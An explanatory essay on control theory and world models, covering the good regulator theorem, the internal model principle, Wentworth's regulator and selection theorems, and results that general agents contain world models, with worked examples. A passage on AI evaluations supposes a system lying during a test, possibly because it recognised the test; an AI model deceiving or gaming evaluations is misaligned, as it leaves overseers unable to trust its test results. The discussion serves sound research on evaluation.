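Conant and Ashby anticipated questions about feedback by distinguishing regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from regulators that respond to the error it has already produced. A cow has both kinds. Its error-controlled reflex works through a centre in the brain that makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold first, and a sensitive thermometer in the brain shows the temperature rising without an earlier fall. The error-controlled reflex acts only as a reserve.

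Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero, whereas cause control can in principle be perfect. They relied for this claim on Conant's 1969 paper, *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*.

A simple case shows why the claim might hold. Suppose a regulator has no memory and senses only the outcome. If the outcome never varies, the regulator always receives the same reading and gives the same response. In a table without repeats, a constant response lets through all the variation in the disturbance, so the outcome can be constant only if the disturbance is.

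This argument applies only if the regulator senses the same quantity it has to keep steady, as the cow's brain does. Conant and Ashby's diagram of error control is less restrictive, since the regulator there senses the system state, S. The regulator that levels a balance also senses the state, which is the weight on the left pan, and it leaves no error.

The argument also holds only if the regulator has no memory. Conant described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of inputs. If a disturbance follows a pattern, early errors may give the regulator all the information it needs later.

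### Removing the last tenth of a degree

Let x be the number of degrees by which a room exceeds its target temperature. The sun heats the room at a rate d, and the regulator heats or cools it at a rate u. The room also drifts back towards the target by itself, which gives

dx/dt = −x + u + d.

With d = 1 and no regulator, the room settles one degree too warm. Proportional control makes the response u proportional to the error x. With a gain of 9, u = −9x, so dx/dt = −10x + 1 and the room settles at x = 0.1.

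A gain of k leaves an error of 1/(1 + k), so a gain of 99 would reduce it to 0.01. No value of k reduces the error to zero, because at x = 0 the regulator would do nothing and the sun would warm the room again. A high gain also magnifies sensor errors, and it can make a system with delays oscillate.

Engineers solve this with an integrator, which adds up the error over time. Let w be its running total, with

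dw/dt = 9x and u = −9x − w.

The integrator can come to rest only when x = 0. The room can then stay at rest only if w = 1, so that the stored value exactly cancels the sun. If the sun comes out at time 0, when x and w are both zero, the temperatures develop as follows:

| Time | Error, proportional control | Error with integrator | Stored value w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
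| 1 | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.0003 | 0.997 |

This regulator senses only the error, so it is a test of Conant and Ashby's claim. If a thermometer rounds to the nearest hundredth of a degree, every reading after about time 3.2 is zero, so the outcome's entropy is also zero, even though the sun still shines at full strength. The claim is therefore false as a general statement about error control.

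It is right about the start of the record, because an error has to appear before the integrator can respond to it. It is also right about disturbances that keep changing unpredictably, such as clouds that come and go at random, because each change produces a new error. A constant disturbance, by contrast, is the most constrained input possible and brings no new information after the first few moments.

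### What Francis and Wonham proved

The internal model principle generalises this example. Francis and Wonham's 1976 theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The plant, which is the engineers' name for the thing under control, and the controller obey linear differential equations with constant coefficients.
- The disturbances and targets come from a known class, such as all constants or all sine waves of a certain frequency.
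- The controller keeps the loop stable and brings the error to zero, and it still does so after small changes in the plant.

Under these conditions, the controller must use feedback from the regulated variable, and its feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets. (Signals that die away by themselves need no copy.)

The integrator is such a copy. Every constant disturbance obeys the equation dd/dt = 0, and once the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same equation, dw/dt = 0. The integrator acquired the particular value, 1, from the early errors, but the rule that the value stays the same was there from the start.

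A sine wave obeys a different equation, so an integrator cannot cancel it. If the sun's heating varies as d = sin t, the regulator with the integrator leaves an error that swings by about 0.078 degrees either way. To remove the error, one can replace the integrator with an oscillator, which has two stored values, p and q:

dp/dt = q + x, dq/dt = −p and u = −9x − p.

When x is zero, p and q keep oscillating at the frequency of the disturbance without further input. The oscillator's frequency has to match the disturbance's. If the disturbance runs 10 per cent faster, the error swings by about 0.092 degrees, only slightly less than the 0.099 degrees that proportional control alone would leave.

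The controller contains a copy of the source of the disturbance, not of the plant, and none of the equations for w, p or q describes the room. If the heating and cooling equipment delivers only 90 per cent of the commanded output, the integrator settles at 1.11 instead of 1, and the error still falls to zero. The error also falls to zero if the room loses heat twice as fast. The designer still needs to know enough about the plant to keep the loop stable, since a controller wired backwards would heat a room that was already too warm.

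The requirement to withstand small changes is essential. A designer who knew that the sun's heating was exactly 1 could drop the integrator and set u = −9x − 1, which also gives zero error, but with the weaker equipment this controller leaves an error of 0.011. A purely cause-controlled regulator does worse. Even if it measures the sunlight perfectly and sets u = −d, it leaves an error of 0.1 with the weaker equipment, the same error that proportional control left with equipment in perfect order.

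The internal model principle reverses Conant and Ashby's ranking of cause control above error control. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states it as two assertions. Error feedback together with perfect regulation implies an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives changes in the system implies both error feedback and an internal model. Cause control acts sooner, which is why it helps the cow, but in these systems it cannot by itself keep regulation perfect as the equipment wears.

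A basic thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, so the temperature moves up and down within a band. The internal model principle does not apply here because the error never settles at zero. Wonham says that error feedback without an internal model can make the error small, but only with high gain. Regulation good enough for a living room therefore needs no internal model, and the reader's objection still holds. A more expensive thermostat with an integrator does have an internal model, which consists of a single number and a rule that keeps that number constant.

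### The abstract version

Wonham also proves a version that uses only sets and functions, with no differential equations. The outside world, the controller and the plant move together in discrete steps. He makes four assumptions:

- Whatever state the whole system starts in, it ends up in a set of states where the state of the outside world fixes everything else.
- In that set, regulation is perfect.
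- While the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, because there is no error to respond to.
- Different states of the outside world eventually lead to different controller states.

Write γ(e) for the controller state that goes with state e of the outside world. Let α be the rule that moves the world forward one step, and let β be the controller's own rule on target. After one step the world is in state α(e), so the controller is in state γ(α(e)). But the controller has only followed its own rule, so it is also in state β(γ(e)). Therefore

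γ(α(e)) = β(γ(e)), for every e.

If γ sent two states of the world to the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases, which the fourth assumption rules out. So γ sends different states of the world to different controller states, and the controller's movements are a faithful copy of the world's.

The equation has the same form as the Hartmanis–Stearns condition, without the inputs. Unlike the 1970 theorem, the principle thus establishes a match between how the controller changes and how the outside world changes.

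The proof is short enough to make a reader suspicious. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation*, an earlier post by Harwood, thought that the theorem assumed its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, but added that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions when they do their job. The proof cannot establish that claim, because it is about engineering.

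In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues examine the principle's assumptions one by one and object to the requirement that the controller run by itself while the system is on target. If there is noise and the target allows a margin of error, the controller must keep reacting to hold the system within that margin, as a basic thermostat does.

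They find it even harder to justify the assumption that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Two coolers in the sunny room could violate it. If each has its own integrator, the room stays on target whenever the two stored values add up to 1, however the coolers divide the work, so the same amount of sunshine can correspond to many controller states.

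Baltieri and colleagues show that without this assumption the controller still models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. Their definition of a model is weaker than Wonham's, however, because it allows the controller to merge states, or even to have only one state. If a room returned to its target temperature unaided, a controller that did nothing would count as a model of it. They also stress that their kind of model is a mapping in the designer's description, not necessarily a mechanism inside the controller.

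Their main result connects this definition to Bayesian reasoning. One can read each controller state as a belief, consisting of the set of environment states that could accompany it. When the integrator holds 1, for example, the belief is that the sun's heating is 1. As the controller and the environment change, these beliefs change according to the rules of Bayesian filtering, which updates beliefs about a changing hidden state. The beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and the filtering is a very simple kind in which observations do not affect them. They conclude that the control theorists' notion of a model is a special case of the Bayesian one.

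### Clocks and a radioactive rock

Researchers in AI alignment have asked whether the principle could serve as a selection theorem for world models. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood (2025) concludes that it does not help much in its present form. He accepts the proof and likes the idea of a model that tracks change, but thinks the conditions fit too many systems that control nothing.

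His simplest example is a pair of accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. The time on each perfectly predicts the time on the other, so each counts as a model of the other. Yet if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before.

He takes another example from Imran Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. High and low waves reach a beach in alternate hours. A high first wave throws a radioactive rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed, and the rock stays where it lands. Its position records the first wave, and its decay shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Together these show whether the present wave is high or low, so the rock appears to model the waves. Thobani argues that a model must make predictions that represent the target system, in a form that an agent can use.

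These examples count against a version of the principle that, as Harwood describes it, assumes the system is already on target. They are weaker objections to Wonham's 2018 version, which requires the system to reach the target from every starting state, because two clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart, and nothing would correct a rock that began on the beach when it should have been on the seabed. The integrator does correct itself. If the sun's heating rises from 1 to 2, an error appears and the stored value climbs to 2. The stored value also drives the cooling, so it arguably meets Thobani's standard, although its only prediction is that the heating will stay the same.

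Some of Harwood's points still stand even if the controller must recover from every starting state. A clock that sets itself by radio signal would meet that requirement, but it controls only its own hands. The theorem doesn't require the controller to affect the plant or the outside world. It also covers only the states in which regulation has already succeeded, whereas an agent that steers the world out of a bad state presumably needs information about bad states too. A controller that runs by itself also cannot keep matching a world that changes at random.

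### A separate result from the 1970 theorem

People often present the internal model principle as the good regulator theorem for differential equations. Baltieri and colleagues say more cautiously that it formalises the earlier claims "in some sense". That is fair to the slogan about regulators and models, but the two theorems have different premises and conclusions:

| | 1970 theorem | Internal model principle |
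|---|---|---|
| What the regulator senses | The system state | The error |
| Effect of responses on later states | None | Essential, through the feedback loop |
| Standard of success | Least possible outcome entropy | Zero error, even after small changes in the plant |
| What the regulator matches | The system state | The source of disturbances and targets |
| Conclusion | The response is a function of the state | The controller can generate the disturbance's pattern by itself |

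The sunny room shows that a regulator can satisfy either conclusion without the other. Take the system state to be the room's temperature. Under proportional control, the regulator's response depends only on that temperature, so the regulator is a model in the 1970 sense. But it contains no copy of what generates the disturbances, and it leaves the room a tenth of a degree too warm.

The regulator with the integrator removes that error, but its response is not a function of the temperature. When the room is on target, the regulator cools it at a rate of 1 in weak sunshine and at a rate of 2 in sunshine twice as strong. If the sunshine is counted as part of the state, the response is a function of the state, but only once the room has settled. Until then, the integrator can hold different values at the same temperature and sunshine, depending on past temperatures. So the regulator with the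 integrator works better, but only the one without it is a model by the 1970 definition.

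## Wentworth's version: when a regulator must store a model

The integrator stores a number because the error it senses no longer shows how strongly the sun is shining. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth worked out more generally what a regulator must remember when useful information arrives before the decision. He first gave the regulator an observation, X, in place of the full system state, S. He then put a memory between the observation and the response, and found conditions under which the memory must match the posterior distribution of S given X.

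### Acting on a partial observation

A gambler looks at the sky each evening and bets on whether it will rain the next day. The system state is rain or no rain. Her observation is one of four equally common kinds of sky. The chance of rain is 0.2 after a clear sky or high thin cloud, 0.6 after a grey sky and 0.9 after a black one.

Wentworth judges a regulator by expected utility, where u(z) is the value of outcome z. Under a policy p(R | X), the expected utility is

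Σ p(x) p(r | x) Q(x, r), summed over x and r,

where Q(x, r) is the average value of giving response r after observation x:

Q(x, r) = Σ p(s | x) p(z | s, r) u(z), summed over s and z.

The total is a sum with a separate part for each observation, so the regulator can choose its best response to one without considering the others. The observation affects Q only through the posterior, p(s | x). Each response therefore has the same value after two observations with the same posterior, and the same responses are best after both. For the gambler, a clear sky and high thin cloud give the same posterior, so any bet on rain is worth as much after one as after the other.

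If several responses tie for best, an optimal regulator could pick one after a clear sky and another after thin cloud, even when both observations give the same posterior. Wentworth rules this out as unnecessary complexity, much as Conant and Ashby ruled out needless randomness. The simplest optimal response is then a function of the posterior. If the observation determines the state, the posterior puts all its probability on that state, and the response becomes a function of the state, as in Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem.

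Like the control tower with its card, the gambler does not need to calculate anything, because a list with one bet for each kind of sky would produce the same behaviour. Harwood therefore classes the result as behavioural, not structural, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

### The same result for entropy

Wentworth did not know whether the result would still hold if the regulator minimised outcome entropy instead, because the best response to one observation can then depend on what happens after a different observation.

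Suppose there are two equally likely observations, x₁ and x₂. After x₂, the outcome is always *b*. After x₁, response r₁ always gives *a*, while r₂ gives *b* nine times in ten and *a* otherwise. Choosing r₂ gives the lower overall entropy, 0.286 bits, because it makes *b* 95 per cent likely. Choosing r₁ makes the outcome after x₁ certain but splits the overall outcomes evenly between *a* and *b*, giving an entropy of 1 bit. If x₂ always led to *a* instead, r₁ would be better, with an entropy of zero against 0.993 bits for r₂.

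Harwood showed in January 2025 that this dependence does no harm. Because entropy is concave, a fact he also used to reprove the 1970 theorem, randomizing the response to any single observation cannot help while the responses to the others stay fixed. The remaining case is a regulator that responds differently to two observations with the same posterior.

Suppose observations x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the regulator gives r₁ after x₁ and r₂ after x₂. A second regulator doesn't distinguish the two observations and, after either, gives r₁ with probability 0.75 and r₂ with probability 0.25. Since the posteriors are equal, each response has the same distribution of outcomes after either observation, so the two regulators produce the same p(Z) overall.

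That distribution is a mixture of two others, p₁ and p₂. The regulator would get p₁ by always giving r₁ after both observations, and p₂ by always giving r₂. By concavity,

H(0.75 p₁ + 0.25 p₂) ≥ 0.75 H(p₁) + 0.25 H(p₂),

with equality only if p₁ and p₂ are identical. If they differ, at least one of the consistent policies has lower entropy than the original regulator, which was therefore not optimal. If they are identical, the different responses make no difference to the outcomes, and the simplicity requirement excludes them. So the simplest regulator that minimises entropy also responds only to the posterior.

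However, the rule that turns posteriors into responses is harder to find when the regulator minimises entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can work out its best response from the current posterior alone, but when the goal is to minimise entropy, the best response also depends on how common the other observations are and how the regulator will respond to them.

### A memory between two rounds of information

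So far the regulator has acted while the observation was still available. In Wentworth's stronger theorem, it sees X, keeps some information M and loses the rest. It then receives further information, Y, which determines the decision problem it faces (Wentworth calls these problems "games"). The regulator chooses its response using only M and Y.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes decisions that maximise expected utility.
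- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from X until Y arrives.
- Memory is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The set of games is rich enough. For any two observations with different posteriors, at least one possible game has different best responses.

The setup also assumes that each game's payoff depends on the system state rather than on the observation itself, and that the probability of each game is independent of the observation.

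The proof uses the regulator's complete plan after an observation, which lists its response to every possible game. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each observation has only one optimal plan.

If two observations x and x′ have the same posterior, every game is the same problem after both, so their optimal plans are identical. If their posteriors differ, the richness condition supplies a game in which the best responses differ, so the plans differ too. The regulator can use only M to choose its plan, so M(x) and M(x′) must differ whenever the posteriors do.

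This sets the least that M can contain. For the most it can contain, suppose that two memory values correspond to the same posterior. The regulator follows the same plan for both, so merging them would change none of its responses and would save memory. A minimal memory therefore has no such duplicates, and

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if p(S | x) = p(S | x′).

Two observations produce the same memory M exactly when they produce the same posterior. This is what Wentworth means when he calls M isomorphic to the posterior.

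Wentworth says that the result holds without the assumption of a single optimal plan, because a regulator with minimal memory will reuse a plan whenever it can. The richness condition must then be stricter. In at least one game, two posteriors must have no best response in common, not just different sets of best responses. Otherwise, the regulator could use a shared response in every game and merge the two memories.

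### The gambler's memory

Suppose the gambler sees the sky in the evening but bets the next morning, before the weather is known. The only information she keeps overnight is a mark on a slip of paper.

When the bookmaker always offers an even bet, she wins £1 if she names the weather correctly and loses £1 if she doesn't. She should name rain when its probability is above 0.5. She needs only two marks, one for the first two skies and one for the last two, even though the four skies have three different posteriors. This game isn't rich enough to require her to remember all three.

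Now suppose that on some mornings the bookmaker offers a different bet, which she may decline. It pays £1 if it rains and costs her £3 if it stays dry. If p is the probability of rain, the bet is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

pounds on average, so it breaks even at 0.75. After a grey sky she would lose 60p on average by accepting, and after a black sky she would gain 60p. Since she doesn't know in the evening which bet will come up, she has to keep these skies apart:

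| Sky | Probability of rain | Even bet | Bet that breaks even at 0.75 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | Dry | Decline | A |
| High thin cloud | 0.2 | Dry | Decline | A |
| Grey | 0.6 | Rain | Decline | B |
| Black | 0.9 | Rain | Accept | C |

She now needs three marks, one for each posterior. No other bet on the rain would require a fourth, because a clear sky and high thin cloud give her the same posterior. A bet on what the sky had looked like could require one, but the theorem excludes bets whose payoff depends on the observation itself.

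The four skies are equally likely, so remembering the sky itself would take 2 bits. The two-mark memory has an entropy of 1 bit and the three-mark memory 1.5 bits. The mutual information between the three marks and the rain is only 0.28 bits, because even a black sky leaves some doubt about the weather. This equals the mutual information between the sky itself and the rain, so the three marks preserve everything the sky reveals about the rain. With two marks, the mutual information falls to 0.23 bits.

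### Exact optimality and minimal memory

The theorem's result depends on how it ranks performance and memory. Suppose the second bet comes up on only one morning in a hundred, and the gambler saves half a bit by giving grey and black skies the same mark. Given that mark, the chance of rain is 0.75, so she gains nothing on average from the second bet, whether she accepts or declines it. With three marks she would have gained 60p on the mornings when the bet followed a black sky, and losing this costs her an average of 0.15p a day.

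Wentworth's conditions still require her to keep the third mark. The regulator minimizes memory only among the options that allow perfect decisions, so no saving in memory can make up for even the slightest loss of utility. An animal or a machine whose memory uses resources it needs elsewhere would often do better to merge posteriors whose difference rarely matters, and so would store less than the theorem requires.

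A regulator can also store more than the posterior. The gambler loses no money by writing down the colour of the sky, the wind and the date. The first half of the proof doesn't use the memory condition, so her notes must still differ whenever the posteriors differ, but they may also differ when the posteriors are the same. Someone who knows how these observations relate to rain could calculate the posterior from the notes. Yet a notebook of raw observations is hardly a model of the weather, and only the requirement of minimal memory excludes it.

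The lower limit on memory is the more robust half of the theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends it to regulators that make mistakes. In that version, a regulator performs measurably worse if its memory merges situations that require opposite, confident bets.

### A label without a forecast

Even when all four conditions hold, M can be a bare label. The gambler's slip has "B" written on it rather than "0.6". In the morning she looks up the mark on a card that lists the right bet for each one. Neither the slip nor the card shows whether rain is likely.

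An observer can't always work out the probability from her behaviour either. If the four skies had meant 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 instead, the same marks and the same card would have been optimal. The observer could conclude from her bets only that B stands for a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. Many bets with different break-even points would narrow the range. Nayebi proves, in a more general setting, that perfect answers to even bets can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined, but that answers to bets at many thresholds reveal them approximately.

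"Equivalent to the posterior" therefore means that the memory draws the same distinctions as the posterior. To turn a mark into a probability, one also needs to know how often rain follows each kind of sky. The designer used that knowledge to write the rule for marking the slip and the card for reading it, and perhaps no one else ever had it. The slip alone is not a model by the standard that Thobani proposes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, because the gambler could not get a usable prediction from it.

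The theorem is still a clear advance on the 1970 result, under which even a nailed shutter qualified as a model. Under Wentworth's conditions, a regulator must carry information about the system over time, and the proof specifies which information. M is therefore a model in the sense of stored information, but not necessarily a mechanism that predicts how the system will change, because S is a single unknown state and the proof contains no rule for how one state leads to the next.

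### Selection theorems

In September 2021, seven months after this result, Wentworth set out a research programme in *Selection Theorems*. He wanted theorems about the properties of agents that some process has selected for performing well. Evolution selects organisms that reproduce, and training an AI system selects settings that score well on an objective. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he said that such selection pressures ought to produce systems with some general properties in common.

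One motivation came from the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Its measurements are very noisy, so it has to track the concentration over time. The cell swims on if the concentration is rising, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is falling. It records recent concentrations by slowly adding methyl groups to its receptors or removing them. Wentworth told AXRP that biologists describe *E. coli* as having an internal model and making decisions, while their equations describe only a simple dynamical system. He wanted mathematics that would connect the two descriptions.

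The methyl groups are a natural candidate for M because they carry information about past sugar into the cell's present decision. But a cell that only chooses between swimming on and tumbling faces a single game, so the theorem is no reason to expect its memory to contain a full posterior over where the sugar is.

Nobody can extract free money from an ideal financial market. Yet the rate at which the market exchanges one share for another can depend on earlier trades, because those trades determine which investors hold the wealth. When it does, no single utility function describes the market. This conflicts with earlier results, known as coherence theorems, which seemed to imply that any trader from whom nobody can extract free money must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Wentworth concluded that the theorems had tacitly assumed preferences that don't depend on history.

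A selection theorem doesn't have to describe every aspect of an agent. *Selection Theorems* gives the example of a result about agents with internal state that reveals something about their goals but very little about their world models. Wentworth's regulator theorem instead describes what the agent remembers and takes the utility function as given. It is the first entry in his follow-up list, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, under the nickname "Gooder Regulator Theorem".

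The theorem shows that a regulator with any other kind of memory either performs worse or uses more memory than it needs. Neither the theorem nor its proof covers selection, so concluding that evolution or training will produce the right kind of memory requires the further premise that the process penalises both faults and gets close to the optimum. Only evidence about the particular process can support that premise.

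### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Beyond memory, the programme's most ambitious question is whether a system that behaves like an agent probably also has the internal structure of one. *Agent structure problem*, a short reference page, calls the idea that it does "a pre-formal conjecture" and traces it within the field to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Wentworth (2022) gave it a more definite form in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. The claim to prove or disprove is that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very likely contains a world model and a search process.

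In the comments on the post, Alex Flint offered possible counterexamples. One was a computer running an automated attack, which might wait a day and then take over machines across the internet despite having no world model and doing no planning. Another reader objected that the attack would work only until someone patched the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would look for another one. Wentworth replied that he had originally meant the premise to include this sort of robustness.

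Flint also described a program that plans without ever settling on a model of the world. It starts with some plan and repeatedly samples a handful of possible world models. It scores each model by how well that model meets the modelling objective, then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in the models that score well. Flint argued that the program should arrive at the same plan as one that first worked out its beliefs, without ever storing those beliefs in memory, though it would generally need more computation.

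This program has both its evidence and its goal while it plans, so Wentworth's regulator theorem does not rule it out. If it had to discard the evidence before learning the goal, the theorem would apply and the program would need to store a model, because whatever it kept would have to distinguish all the relevant posteriors.

Look-up tables are a more basic obstacle. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) points out that any successful policy could have an equivalent giant table that lists an action for every sequence of observations. The table behaves like an agent but lacks the world model, planning module and representation of values that the post associates with one. The post suggests limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every observation sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so the limit would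 exclude large tables but might allow compact programs with the same behaviour.

Like Wentworth's condition on memory, this limit excludes wasteful designs. However, Wentworth's condition restricts only the information that passes from the first round to the second, not the size of the rule that reads the memory. If the bookmaker had a million different bets, the gambler could still use three marks and look up her response in a table with three million entries.

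A reader of Wentworth's 2022 post asked why the regulator theorem doesn't already solve the agent-like structure problem. One reason is that the theorem assumes the regulator has a memory in a known place, between two rounds of information, and then determines what that memory distinguishes. A solution would have to start from behaviour and show that such a memory exists. It would also have to show that there is a search process, and the gambler's card involves no search.

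The 2024 post acknowledges that a solution is far off. The goal is a formula that would give a minimum amount of agent structure from a system's size, running time and performance, but the post leaves "agent structure" undefined. According to the post, there is not yet even a conjecture, because a conjecture would need a statement precise enough to prove or disprove. The post also leaves open the possibility that some policies perform perfectly with no agent structure.

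### Evaluations of AI systems as regulators

A post from August 2025, *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, applies these results to testing AI systems. It treats the evaluator as a regulator that should produce the outcome "pass" if a system has some desired property and "fail" otherwise. It suggests that evaluators will have to become more complicated as the systems do, and that tests for traits such as honesty would eventually amount to a partial model of the AI system.

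The outcome needs a different definition before either theorem can apply. If the outcomes are "pass" and "fail", an evaluator that passes every system achieves zero entropy and is optimal by the 1970 criterion. S should instead be the property being tested for, X the system's behaviour in the test and R the verdict, with correct verdicts counted as good outcomes. Wentworth's simpler result then applies, but it implies only that the best verdict depends on how probable the property is given the observed behaviour.

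Wentworth's stronger theorem doesn't apply to an evaluator that gives a single verdict, because no later information determines which game it faces and nothing forces it to compress what it observed. A pass or fail decision requires only two memory values, however complicated the system is. The theorem also has no bearing on how realistic a test environment must be, because the environment helps produce X, and the proof takes X as given.

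A reply to the post similarly objects that the connection to the theorem is unclear. It argues that hidden properties are hard to measure in every science, and that the remedy is to measure simple things and validate them extensively. For example, testers can vary the prompt, or check whether a system understands that its behaviour is deceptive. The post's worry is still reasonable. A system that lies during a test may intend to deceive, or it may have recognised the test and concluded that lying was expected. If both kinds of system behave identically in the test, no evaluator can use that behaviour to tell them apart, no matter what the evaluator remembers.

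The stronger theorem does fit one version of the evaluation problem. Suppose a laboratory tests a system and publishes a brief report, which a hospital, a bank and a games company later use to decide whether to adopt the system. The report is M, and the user's identity is Y. Each user tolerates a different risk of dishonesty, so a plain "pass", like the gambler's two marks, would be adequate for only one threshold. If the users' thresholds vary enough, the shortest report that serves them all perfectly must distinguish every probability of dishonesty that the tests could establish, but it need not describe how the system works.

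## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Wentworth's theorem does not require a regulator to know how one state leads to the next. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals in its environment, its choices reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

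The result bears on an old dispute in AI about whether intelligent agents need a world model. A model-based agent plans with an explicit model of its environment, while a model-free agent learns directly which actions work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from agents that simply sense and act. Richens and colleagues concluded that an agent cannot become generally capable without learning a world model.

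### Environment, goals and failure rate

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The quantity to recover is P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads next to state s′. These probabilities don't change over time, the agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with bounded error. This is a model in the predictive sense, since anyone who has the estimates can simulate the environment under any policy.

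A goal consists of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each sub-goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, any one of which is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps, with the right result at each, or find an engineer and report the fault.

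The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and gives a single action. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible robot would deal with the fault 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside, how it learned its policy or whether its preferences are consistent.

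### The either-or method

Suppose a robot works in a building with an unreliable door. When the robot presses a button, the door opens with probability 0.3, but the experimenter doesn't know this number. The experimenter gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most k times;
- turn right first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

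The robot may have to find its way back to the button after each attempt. It has unlimited time and can get back from anywhere, so this never reduces its chance of success. The first turn doesn't affect the door either. The best achievable chance for each alternative therefore depends only on the probability that the door opens:

| k | Left: at most k openings | Right: more than k openings | Best choice | Acceptable at δ = 0.5 |
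|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | left | left |

The best possible robot turns right for k = 0, 1 and 2, and left from k = 3 onwards. The experimenter sees the switch at three out of ten and estimates the probability as 0.3. In general, the switch comes at the median number of openings, which is never more than one away from the average.

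A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse alternative only when that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. So it might first turn left at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

The experimenter only needs the robot's first action for each goal and never has to watch the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the goal from a model and a policy. Their method recovers the model from the policy and the goals.

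### The error bound

The main theorem states that if an agent in such an environment has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1, its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with ten attempts at the door has depth 21, because each attempt adds two sub-goals (pressing the button and getting a particular result) and the first turn adds one more. With N attempts, the depth n is 2N + 1, so the bound becomes √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))).

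The proof uses the value of k where the agent switches. The agent's choices there imply that the number of openings is at least k with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and at most k with at least the same probability. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of landing t or more standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below it. Together, these give t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ), so k lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), and dividing by N gives the bound.

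| P | Depth n | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the agent may succeed only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent, but its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.1 because the goals are so deep. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as n grows.

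In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals need not learn about rare transitions. Their either-or goals are an example. If the door opens one time in a hundred, it has a 0.78 probability of staying shut through 25 attempts, so the best robot always turns left, as it would if the door never opened. Its choice first differs at 69 attempts, or a depth of 139.

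However, an agent may need to know about a rare event even when the upper bound on the error is large, because other goals of the same depth may require that knowledge. Suppose the building also has a machine that tosses a fair coin, and the robot must either turn left and get the door to open once, or turn right and get ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about 0.001. A robot with a small failure rate must turn left if the door opens one time in a hundred, but right if it never opens. Whether an agent needs to know about a rare event therefore depends on the alternatives in its goals.

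### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve at the step after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for all of these goals, its policy is consistent with any value between 0 and 1 for any individual transition probability. This is because every action might have the same effect, in which case all choices are equally good and any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

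The agent's choices still show how its actions rank by their chance of success. If it pulls the left of two levers to turn on a light, the left lever must be at least as likely to work as the right one, though either could have almost any probability. In the either-or goals, the first turn only shows the agent's choice, and the door later determines whether the goal is met. In an immediate goal, the same action has to bring about the result, so the agent cannot bet on an event without also causing it.

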